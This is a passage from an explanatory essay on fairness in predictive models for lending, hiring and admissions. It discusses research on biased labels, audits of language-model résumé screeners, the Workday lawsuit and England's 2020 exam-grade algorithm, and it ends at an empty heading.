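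Dutch medical schools for decades used a lottery that gave applicants with higher marks better odds. In the 1990s Meike Vernooy, whose marks averaged 9.6 out of 10, lost three times. After a public outcry the government guaranteed places to applicants who averaged 8 or more. It later abolished the lottery, and then parliament allowed universities to bring it back. The harm a lottery does is easy to see in a case like Vernooy's, but people wrongly rejected by a model usually cannot prove that the model was wrong.

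Finally, an institution can stop using predictions. Amazon scrapped a model for screening résumés after discovering it was biased against women. Oregon withdrew a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate after critics found racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Both then had to rely on rules or human judgement, and lost whatever useful information their models had provided.

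### Who pays for 100 extra loans

A hypothetical lender makes 1,000 one-year loans of $10,000 each. It earns $1,500 on each loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on each default. If 5% of borrowers default, its profit is $1,125,000. It breaks even on borrowers with a 20% risk of default, so it turns away anyone riskier.

A new law now makes it approve 100 more applicants, whose default rate is 30%. The 30 defaults cost it $180,000 and the 70 repaid loans earn $105,000, so the expected net loss is $75,000. Policy can change who bears it:

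| Policy | Lender | Borrowers who repay | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender absorbs the loss | −$75,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The lender charges every borrower more | 0 | −$75,000 | 0 |
| The government covers 80% of default losses on the new loans | +$69,000 | 0 | −$144,000 |

If the lender absorbs the loss, its profit falls by about 7%. If it raises its prices, the 1,020 borrowers who repay each pay about $74 more. The increase works only if the law also binds the lender's competitors, since safe borrowers could otherwise go elsewhere. Under the guarantee, taxpayers pay almost twice the net loss, and the lender makes money on loans it would have refused. A guarantee covering about 42% of the default losses would have let the lender break even on those loans.

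The calculation assumes that 30% of the new borrowers will default. If the lender had overestimated the risk and only 15% defaulted, it would make $37,500 on the new loans, and nobody would have to pay for them.

### When a loan harms the borrower

The table leaves out the 30 people who default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how lending affects borrowers' credit scores. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. On those figures, the 100 new borrowers gain 7.5 points on average. If 40% of them defaulted instead of 30%, they would lose 15 points on average, and the law would have harmed the group it was meant to help. Lending lowers the average score once more than a third of borrowers default.

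Liu, Dean and colleagues applied the model to about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, as in the example, requiring equal approval rates for Black and white applicants lowered the Black group's average score, but requiring equal rates only among people who would repay did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule lowered the group's average score. A lender facing such losses turns away anyone with more than about a 9% risk of default, so many of the people it rejects would benefit from a loan.

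The researchers assumed the size of the score changes and followed borrowers through only one round of lending. They also assumed that a refusal does no harm, although someone who cannot borrow to repair a car may lose a job. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a lending policy by approvals alone. The researchers also found that extra approvals are less likely to do harm if the lender has been underestimating the group's ability to repay.

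*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines whether fairer lending can eventually pay for itself. In its model, applicants reapply with scores changed by earlier decisions. If a policy never lowers any group's approval rate, giving enough weight to fairness can leave both the lender and the disadvantaged group better off, provided that borrowers accepted at the lender's break-even point end up cheaper to serve than if it had refused them. That is plausible in the paper's example, where a borrower with a 20% risk gains 30 points on average. If the policy also cuts approvals for the other group, the lender's gains have to outweigh its losses there.

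Some of the $75,000 might therefore be an investment. But the lender recovers it only if the borrowers return, and they may take their better scores to a competitor. That is an argument for sharing the cost through public funds. Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender that measures its success by accuracy can appear to improve because its applicants have become less creditworthy.

### Human judgement as the alternative

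Taking a decision away from a model usually means giving it to people, who may discriminate more. The St George's program learned its penalties from the school's own assessors. Narayanan cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others in which an algorithm cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, and reduced racial disparities. Real courts may not get these results, because judges decide how to use the scores. After Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in largely white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties.

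People are also harder to inspect. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law works better against algorithms than against the human decision-makers it was designed for. They give three reasons:

- An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so a disparity shows up clearly in the statistics.
- An expert can run it again with one input changed, or test an alternative on the same applicants.
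- It is a single process, without the mixture of moods, habits and workplace culture behind a manager's choice.

Plaintiffs in discrimination cases normally have to identify a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as one class because thousands of managers had used their discretion in different ways. In 2025, by contrast, a federal court in California described Workday's system for recommending job applicants as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action.

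Kim and Eisler think such cases are rare because applicants seldom know that an algorithm rejected them and cannot see how it treated everyone else. They would let testers submit fictitious applications, make firms report outcomes by group and give regulators access to the totals. They model the reporting on the workforce reports that the EEOC has proposed to stop collecting.

Kim and Eisler are persuasive about detecting a disparity but less so about justifying it. They expect a company to struggle to defend a model that its engineers cannot explain, but the Uniform Guidelines let an employer validate a model without understanding how it works. Rerunning a model also would not reveal whether the ratings behind it were biased, since it would give the same results in both versions of the A and B example. They concede that fixing a disparity may require attention to race, which the courts increasingly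 restrict.

### When legislatures do not act

Washington's credit score ban shows how politically difficult a policy decision can be. Kreidler first asked the legislature for a ban in 2021. The bill stalled after passing a Senate committee, the news site State of Reform reported. He then imposed the ban by emergency rule. A judge struck that rule down within months, and Kreidler tried again with a permanent one.

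In 2022 Judge Indu Thomas found credible information in the record that the use of credit scores is discriminatory (Insurance Journal, *Judge Finds Washington Commissioner Exceeded Authority on Credit Score Ban*, 2022). She still ruled against Kreidler, the state insurance commissioner, because a state statute allowed the practice and he had no authority to override it. Kreidler announced that he would not appeal (Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, 2022) and said the legislature was the best place to settle the matter. The trade groups that had sued him agreed that it was a policy choice for legislators.

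Narayanan knows that his approach runs this risk. He notes that redistribution is unpopular in the United States, and thinks researchers should try to change public opinion instead of working around it. Until they succeed, models will keep turning the same people away or charging them more. A firm makes policy without a vote whether it corrects its own model or leaves it as it is.

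## Whether labels misstate merit in hiring and admissions

A firm that doesn't adjust its model is trusting the records the model was trained on. In hiring and admissions, those records are mostly people's judgments, such as recruiters' decisions about whom to call, supervisors' ratings, and committees' votes on applicants. The evidence on how fairly these people judge merit varies widely between employers and kinds of record.

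### Callbacks

Researchers can test recruiters by sending them applications from invented people whose names suggest different races. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, report sending more than 83,000 such applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to each job. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

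Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black names. So the contact rates must have been about 23% for Black names and 25% for the other names, an impact ratio of roughly 0.92. As a group, these employers would pass the four-fifths rule even though they treated equally qualified people differently by race.

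Kline and colleagues assigned the names at random, so the two groups were equally qualified and a difference in base rates cannot explain the gap. If a model were trained on these callbacks, the gap would be bias in its labels. The gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, which implies an average gap of about 5 percentage points at those companies. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected no more than one to be a false positive. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants over 40 were contacted 0.6 percentage points less often than younger applicants.

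A developer who trained a model on callbacks from one of those 23 companies would have much worse labels than one who used a typical company's. But the recruiters in the experiment were reacting to names, which a developer would normally delete. The model could then learn the penalty only through proxies, such as attendance at a historically Black college.

Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms caused the differences between companies, because the gaps varied little by which outside vendor ran a company's hiring website. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps. That could mean central recruiters discriminate less, although such companies may differ in other ways.

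### Supervisors' ratings

An employer that distrusts its callbacks can train a model on performance ratings instead. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied ratings of nearly 30,000 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Managers rated women higher than men on performance but lower on "potential", and the lower potential ratings accounted for 30–50% of the gap in promotions. Women later outperformed men who had received the same potential rating. Unless the later performance ratings favoured women, the managers had underestimated women's potential. A model would have learned that mistake if it were trained on the company's potential ratings, but not if it were trained on its performance ratings.

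The evidence on race is less clear. In 1985 Kurt Kraiger and Kevin Ford pooled 74 studies of white raters and 14 of Black raters, and found that each group gave higher ratings to its own race. Paul Sackett and Cathy DuBois disputed this in 1991 with large military and civilian samples. In 2003 Philip Roth, Allen Huffcutt and Philip Bobko compared supervisors' ratings with objective measures of quality, output and absence. The gaps between Black and white workers on the objective measures were about the same size as in the ratings, or somewhat larger.

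That last result is evidence against the assumption that a gap in ratings is mostly prejudice, because a gap created by prejudiced raters should shrink when nobody is rating. But prejudice can also lower output, as in the hostile workplace that Barocas and Selbst described. Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente studied cashiers in a French grocery chain, whose schedules paired them with different managers more or less at random. Minority cashiers were absent more often and scanned items more slowly when they worked under managers whom a psychological test had identified as biased. Under unbiased managers, they did significantly better than the majority cashiers. A model trained on the tills' records would therefore underestimate minority applicants, even though the records are accurate.

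### Models trained on past hires

Amazon began building a recruiting model in 2014 and soon had trouble with biased hiring records. Reuters reported in 2018 that the model gave applicants one to five stars and had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised those terms but could not be sure that the model would not penalise others, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is good evidence that a model can learn such a penalty, but without published figures on the model's accuracy, it does not show how large the penalty usually is.

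*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) is a much more informative study. It uses 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The researchers trained a model on the interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired if interviewed. They then simulated which applicants the model would have chosen to interview between January 2018 and April 2019, given the same number of interview places as the recruiters had filled.

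They also built a second model that deliberately gives some places to people it knows little about. It scores each applicant as

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

where uncertainty is larger for people whose education, experience and other recorded facts are unusual in the training data. The model adds the results of its choices to that data, so the bonus for an unfamiliar kind of applicant shrinks as the model learns how such applicants do.

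| | Recruiters | Model that only predicts | Model that also explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired after interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models chose candidates whom the company was far more likely to hire than those the recruiters chose. At those rates, the 2,275 interviews in the simulated period would produce about 230 successful candidates for the recruiters, 730 for the first model and 610 for the second. An employer that looked only at those figures would pick the first model and more than halve the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The second model learned from the same kind of label, so the label alone did not determine the disparity. Much of the difference between the models came from whether they looked for evidence about people the company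 had rarely interviewed.

Li and colleagues conclude that a firm need not trade diversity against quality. That is true compared with the company's recruiters, but the exploring model's hiring rate was 5 points lower than the purely predictive model's, at least over those 16 months. Some of that gap may be temporary, since the exploring model passes over some promising applicants now to predict better later.

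The hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the models chose. The estimates rest on the assumption that these people would have done as well as interviewed applicants with similar records. This is plausible here because the recruiters never met the applicants and had little information that the researchers lacked.

The larger doubt is about the label "hired", which reflects managers' judgement, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The study therefore does not show that either model found better workers. Li and colleagues also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of employees. Both models' scores seemed to predict these better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters, but the data was noisy and also depended on managers' judgements.

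The study gives stronger evidence against models that imitate recruiters. Some developers train a model to predict who got an interview, or count everyone who did not get one as a failure. Among the people this company interviewed, those recruiters would favour most strongly were no more likely to be hired than the rest, and perhaps slightly less likely. A model that predicted the recruiters' choices perfectly would therefore have been poor at finding people the company wanted.

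### Language models as screeners

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to score résumés without training it on their own hires. The model then doesn't learn from the employer's biased records, but it may have learned similar biases from its training text. Auditors look for these biases much as Kline and colleagues did, by changing the name on a résumé and comparing the scores.

In a study published in 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than similar men, but Black men lower than similar white men. At a typical cutoff, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Johann Gaebler, Sharad Goel and colleagues tested models on real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and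 found that the models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that models that seemed unbiased in simple tests favoured Black over white candidates and women over men when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably help, but altering how they represented race and sex internally usually brought the gap below 1%.

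A 2024 audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found a strong bias in the other direction. They tested models that measure how closely a résumé resembles a job description, and the results favored white-associated names in 85% of tests. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and how an employer uses it. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these audits, so an employer would have to test its own system with its own prompt.

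A model can pass such a test and still choose badly, as Narayanan pointed out about bias audits. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found in 2025 that language models favor résumés they generated. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

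### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over AI screening is against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and been rejected every time. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race. He sued in February 2023, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026).

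Workday replied that it sells software and employs none of the people who reject applicants. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but allowed him to amend it. He then argued, among other things, that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software. Federal discrimination law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. According to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the EEOC argued in an April 2024 brief that Workday could be liable.

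In July 2024, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the theory that Workday could be liable as an employer's agent (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024). She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday's tools, and she cited *Manhart* for the rule that an employer cannot escape liability by handing its functions to someone else. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, describes the limit she set. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not its agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated on purpose, according to a summary by Midpage, which left the disparate impact claims.

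In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had objected that employers use its tools differently and that applicants have different qualifications. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin answered that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendations had a disparate impact on people over 40. At this stage Mobley only had to make a plausible case, and certification mainly allowed the court to notify potential members. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called this standard a "low bar". According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday told the court that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its system in the relevant period.

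In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination act allows job applicants, not only employees, to bring disparate impact claims, according to HR Dive. On June 22 she let the plaintiffs add claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she did so because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Applicants who live and apply for jobs in other states may therefore be able to use California law. Under that act, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. In the same ruling, Lin rejected a new claim by an Asian American plaintiff because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

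The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. In May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data. The plaintiffs tried again and lost in July, because the data is in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open.

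On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the collective's members. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

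Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about the feature's effect because the plaintiffs are not a random sample of applicants. People join such a case because almost every employer has rejected them, so their experiences will look similar whether or not the tools made things worse. Comparing rejection rates for all applicants with the features on and off would be much more useful.

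No court has yet tested whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether their scores predict job performance. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which would make past hiring the label. Workday denies this. One disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. If it does only that, its scores may depend little on past hiring, and their validity would depend mainly on whether people with a strong match do the job better.

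A 2025 experiment may weaken Workday's argument that recruiters make the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, people followed them up to 90% of the time.

### Past admissions decisions

Some universities have trained models on the decisions of their own admissions staff, as St George's did. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using one called GRADE in 2013 to sort applicants to its doctoral program. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen built it as a logistic regression that predicted how likely the committee was to admit each person. Its inputs included grades, test scores, previous universities and words in recommendation letters. Staff could concentrate on borderline cases, and the time they spent reviewing applications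 fell by at least 74%.

At least one member of the department still looked at every application. But Waters and Miikkulainen judged GRADE by the time it saved and by its agreement with the committee, and neither measures whether the committee was choosing the best researchers. Critics worried that GRADE would repeat past preferences, such as a preference for applicants from famous universities. The department stopped using it in 2020, saying it had become too difficult to maintain.

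Universities can also deliberately depart from academic merit in admissions. Many selective American universities gave weight to race until the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard, and many still favour athletes and the children of graduates. Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend a dozen of the most selective private universities as middle-class children with the same test scores. The preferences that gave the richest children an advantage in admissions did not predict success after college, while academic credentials did. A model trained on these decisions would learn to favour rich applicants for reasons that have little to do with their later success.

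Jinsook Lee, Emma Harvey and colleagues (2024) trained a model on past admissions decisions at a selective American university and used it to rank applicants for review. When they removed race as an input, the top-ranked applicants were less diverse, but their academic merit was hardly higher. The labels came from decisions that had taken race into account, so the simulation does not show what a committee that had never considered race would have decided.

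The rankings were also unstable. When the researchers retrained the model, at most 9% of applicants were in the top fifth every time. More than half of the places in that group therefore depended on chance differences between training runs, and dropping race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. This is another example of model multiplicity, and here a slightly lower rank could mean that nobody reads an application closely.

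### England's 2020 exam grades

When England cancelled school exams in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without any exam results. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most A-level classes, Ofqual ignored the estimated grades and kept only the ranking. It decided how many pupils in a school should get each grade with a formula that simplifies to

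share this year = share in past years + r × (share predicted for this class − share predicted for past classes)

The predictions came from pupils' earlier exam results, and r is the fraction of pupils for whom such results existed. Suppose 10% of a school's pupils used to get an A in chemistry, although their earlier results predicted 12%. If the earlier results of this year's pupils predict 15% and r is 1, then 13% get an A. The formula gives those grades to the pupils their teachers ranked highest.

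Ofqual wanted national standards to stay roughly the same, and the algorithm achieved that. But an outstanding pupil at a school with a poor record could not get a top grade unless the algorithm allotted one to the school. Pupils in very small classes got their teachers' grades, which were more generous. This helped private schools, which have more such classes. The algorithm lowered about 39% of teachers' grades in England. After four days of protest, the government abandoned it and let pupils keep their teachers' grade if it was higher.

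About 38% of the replacement grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before, so teachers had plainly been generous overall. They may also have been more generous to some pupils than to others. Gill Wyness had found in 2016 that only 16% of university applicants got exactly the A-level results their teachers predicted, and that three quarters did worse. Among high achievers, though, teachers were more likely to underestimate pupils from poor families. Nobody sat the exams, so there is no way to check which set of grades was right for a particular pupil.

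### Test scores and college grades

A university can avoid copying past decisions by predicting how applicants will do once they arrive, usually from their test scores and school grades. John Young's 2001 review for the College Board, which runs the SAT, found that in the United States these predictions overestimated Black students' first-year averages by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale and Hispanic students' by about 0.08, and slightly underestimated women's. If college grades are a fair measure, admissions tests do not understate how well Black applicants go on to perform.

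Part of the gap is probably a statistical side effect of imperfect tests, as Herman Aguinis, Steven Culpepper and Charles Pierce argued in 2010. Suppose that college grades depend only on academic preparation, that one standard deviation of preparation is worth 0.5 grade points, and that two groups differ by one standard deviation on average. If 10% of the variation in test scores within each group is noise, a high score from the less prepared group is more likely to include some luck. Among students with the same score, that group's expected grades are lower by

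0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 points

even though neither the test nor the grading is biased. On these invented figures, noise would explain a little under half of the overestimate for Black students. Aguinis and colleagues later looked at data from 176 colleges and found that the errors varied considerably from one college to another, which suggests that conditions at the college matter too.

The grades may instead be too low, since some teachers mark pupils differently by group. Simon Burgess and Ellen Greaves compared 11-year-olds' marks on England's national tests, given by outside examiners, with separate assessments by the pupils' own teachers. Teachers tended to give Black Caribbean and Black African pupils lower assessments than white pupils with the same test marks, and Indian and Chinese pupils higher ones. At a Californian community college, Robert Fairlie, Florian Hoffmann and Philip Oreopoulos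 found that gaps between white and minority students in grades and dropout rates shrank by 20–50% when the instructor also belonged to a minority. Grades alone do not show whether those students learned more or their instructors marked them differently.

The dispute matters to a university that wants to use race in its predictions. A model with race as an input would lower its forecasts for Black applicants to remove the overestimate, which improves the forecasts only if the grades are fair. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking each racial group separately, since lowering every forecast in a group by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

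### What would show that a label is biased

Kline and colleagues could prove bias in callbacks because they used fictitious applicants. Researchers can't do the same with performance ratings, which employees receive for real work over years, so they need another way to test whether ratings are fair.

One way to check ratings for bias is to compare them with an independent measure of the same quality, as Burgess and Greaves did with outside examiners. If people from group B do better on that measure than people from group A with the same rating, the raters have probably been too hard on B. When B has the lower average, noise in the ratings would by itself make B's members do slightly worse than A's at the same rating, so if they do better, the difference probably understates the bias. For the same reason, finding no difference does not show that the raters were unbiased.

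An independent measure still covers only the people the employer hired or the university admitted. An institution can learn about the others by accepting a random sample of them, or by using cases where chance already affects who gets in. The company that Li and colleagues studied assigned applicants to recruiters at random. After allowing for the type of job, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Candidates chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting talent that the records missed.

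The same design can test for bias. Suppose that strict and lenient recruiters each see 1,000 applicants from each group, and that the company later learns how many of those they pass would do the job well:

| | Passed by strict recruiters | Of whom good | Passed by lenient recruiters | Of whom good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 15 | 80 | 21 |
| Group B | 50 | 15 | 80 | 27 |

The lenient recruiters pass 30 more people from each group than the strict ones do. Of those 30, 6 (20%) are good in group A and 12 (40%) are good in group B. Borderline applicants from B are twice as likely to be good, so the recruiters have been holding B to a higher standard, even though the strict recruiters pass both groups at the same rate and with the same results. The comparison works only if strict and lenient recruiters rank applicants in much the same order, which seemed to be true at the company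 Li and colleagues studied.

If the people who judge the results share the recruiters' prejudice, they will miss some of the 12, and the two groups may look alike.

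## Whether repayment records misstate risk in credit

A lender can tell whether it chose a good borrower by whether the loan is repaid, without relying on a supervisor's opinion. A prejudiced clerk would record the same repayment history as a fair one. The claim that a model only appears accurate because its labels are bad is therefore hardest to defend in lending.

Even so, a lender may approve one group less often for several different reasons:

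- The groups may really differ in risk, often because past exclusion left one of them with less savings.
- Some people have thin credit files, with few loans or few years of history, so a credit score predicts their behaviour less precisely.
- A borrower may default partly because the loan was expensive.
- The lender never learns how the people it rejected would have repaid.

Thin files and real differences in risk do not make repayment records wrong, although a thin file makes repayment harder to predict. High loan prices and missing applicants are more troubling because they can make the records misstate a group's risk.

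### Real differences in risk

In 2007 the Federal Reserve reported to Congress on credit scores, using about 300,000 credit files that it had matched to Social Security data on race. Black people had lower scores on average. They also fell behind on payments more often than white people with the same score, so the scores did not exaggerate their risk. Noise in the scores could explain some of this difference in late payments, an effect that Aguinis and colleagues described for college entrance tests, but it does not explain the lower average scores.

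Savings probably explain part of it. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median white family had a net worth of $285,000 and the median Black family $44,900. Using bank records, Peter Ganong and colleagues found that Black households cut their spending about 50% more than white households after a similar loss of income, and that differences in cash and other liquid savings accounted for nearly all of this gap. A family that has to cut spending when its income falls may well miss a loan payment too.

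More accurate models can widen disparities of this kind. Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared a traditional statistical model with machine learning on about nine million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. Machine learning predicted default somewhat better. It lowered the estimated risk for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated market, lenders using it approved slightly more people overall and charged more unequal interest rates. Most of the improvement in prediction came from fitting more complicated patterns and very little from inferring borrowers' race, so removing proxies for race would have done little to reduce the disparity.

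### Thin files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to property deeds, lender data, and a marketing company's information about people's backgrounds. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had predicted defaults among mortgage applicants. They also checked whether rejected applicants had defaulted on another debt, such as a car loan.

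The score was 7–9% less likely to rank someone who would default as riskier than someone who would not among minority and low-income applicants than among other applicants. If it ranked 85% of such pairs correctly among other applicants, it would rank about 77–79% correctly among these groups.

One possible cause of the gap is that a single formula is fitted mostly to the majority. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training a separate model for each group and by giving minority borrowers more weight. Neither helped much, even with machine learning and hundreds of facts from each file. The contents of the files mattered more, with short histories, past defaults and little variety in accounts explaining roughly half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default, whose behaviour may be harder to predict.

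Kleinberg and colleagues found that using race made predictions of college grades much more useful. The benefit seems small in credit, presumably because knowing an applicant's race does not make up for a credit file with almost no records.

It may seem odd that noise could lower a group's approval rate, since it makes some people look better than they are. But a lender that knows a score is noisy will give it less weight and assume the applicant is closer to average. Suppose that creditworthiness and noise both follow bell curves, and that creditworthiness has a standard deviation of one unit. The lender's best estimate is then

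average + (score − average) ÷ (1 + noise²)

where "noise" is the standard deviation of the score's error. Blattner and Nelson estimated that this noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Let it be 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B, and let the two groups be equally creditworthy. For an applicant who scores one unit above average, the lender's estimate is 0.80 above average in A but only 0.45 in B. If it approves everyone whose estimate is at least half a unit above average, it approves 29% of A and 23% of B. The impact ratio is 0.79, although the groups are equally good risks.

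With a cutoff half a unit below average, the same lender would approve 71% of A and 77% of B. Noise therefore hurts a group most when lenders are selective, and can help it when they approve most applicants.

Blattner and Nelson simulated the American mortgage market as if credit scores were equally precise for everyone, leaving real differences in risk unchanged. The gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants shrank by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had been wrong to reject. The simulation ignores interest rates and depends on assumptions such as bell-curve distributions, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

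The problem also perpetuates itself, because people build a credit file mainly by borrowing. Federal research summarised by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax found that people in poorer neighbourhoods are less likely to start a file by sharing a relative's account and more likely to start one with an unpaid bill sent to a debt collector.

### Defaults that the price helped to cause

Fuster and Paul Willen studied adjustable-rate mortgages whose payments had dropped along with interest rates. They estimated that halving a borrower's payment cuts the risk of falling behind by about 55%. The borrowers did nothing to earn the reductions, so this is good evidence that the size of the payment itself affects whether people fall behind.

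Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, 10% of borrowers would default on a loan at 10% interest and 13% would default at 25% interest. The higher rate raises the monthly payment on a three-year, $10,000 loan from about $323 to $398. A lender that wrongly thinks B is riskier charges A 10% and B 25%. Per 1,000 loans to each group, it records 100 defaults in A and 130 in B. These records are accurate, but a model trained on them without accounting for the interest rate will repeat the lender's mistake. HUD's 2020 test would have cleared this lender, because its borrowers in B do default more often.

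Economists disagree about how often lenders charge groups different prices for the same risk. Robert Bartlett and colleagues studied mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that cover the loss if a borrower defaults. The companies charge lenders for this guarantee according to a fixed grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, so two borrowers in the same cell pose the same credit risk to the lender. Within the same cell, Black and Hispanic borrowers still paid higher interest rates. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that higher rates on these and federally insured loans cost Black and Hispanic borrowers over $450 million a year. Lenders that used algorithms to make decisions had about the same gap as other lenders on guaranteed loans, but a smaller gap on insured loans.

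Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found similar gaps in interest rates on federally insured mortgages. They also found that minority borrowers paid less in "points", upfront fees that buy a lower rate, and that this difference fully offset the gap in rates.

Even if Bartlett and colleagues are right, the gap in interest rates is too small to cause many defaults. An early draft of their paper estimated it at about 0.08 percentage points for home purchases, which adds around $14 a month to a $300,000 mortgage at 4%. The interest rate is a more plausible cause of default in personal loans, where rates vary far more.

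### People the lender turned away

A lender that overestimates a group's risk will make few loans to that group, so it will have little chance to discover the mistake. Blattner and Nelson got around this partly by using examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law meant to encourage banks to lend in their own communities. Banks approve more mortgages shortly before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would normally have narrowly rejected, so their repayments indicate how risky such people are. If they default about as often as the bank's other borrowers, the bank's screening was doing little to distinguish risky applicants from safe ones.

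Will Dobbie and colleagues studied a British high-cost lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners roughly at random, so the researchers could compare borderline applicants from different groups. Borderline applicants who were immigrants or older earned the lender more long-run profit than others did, so the examiners had been too strict with them. The company judged its examiners on a short-run measure, which showed no sign of bias. Dobbie and colleagues calculated that a machine-learning model trained to predict long-run profit would have earned the lender more and removed the bias.

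Lenders therefore have to choose a label too. Default is a real event, but the measured risk of a group can differ depending on whether the label is "defaulted within a few months" or "lost the lender money over several years."

### The Upstart dispute

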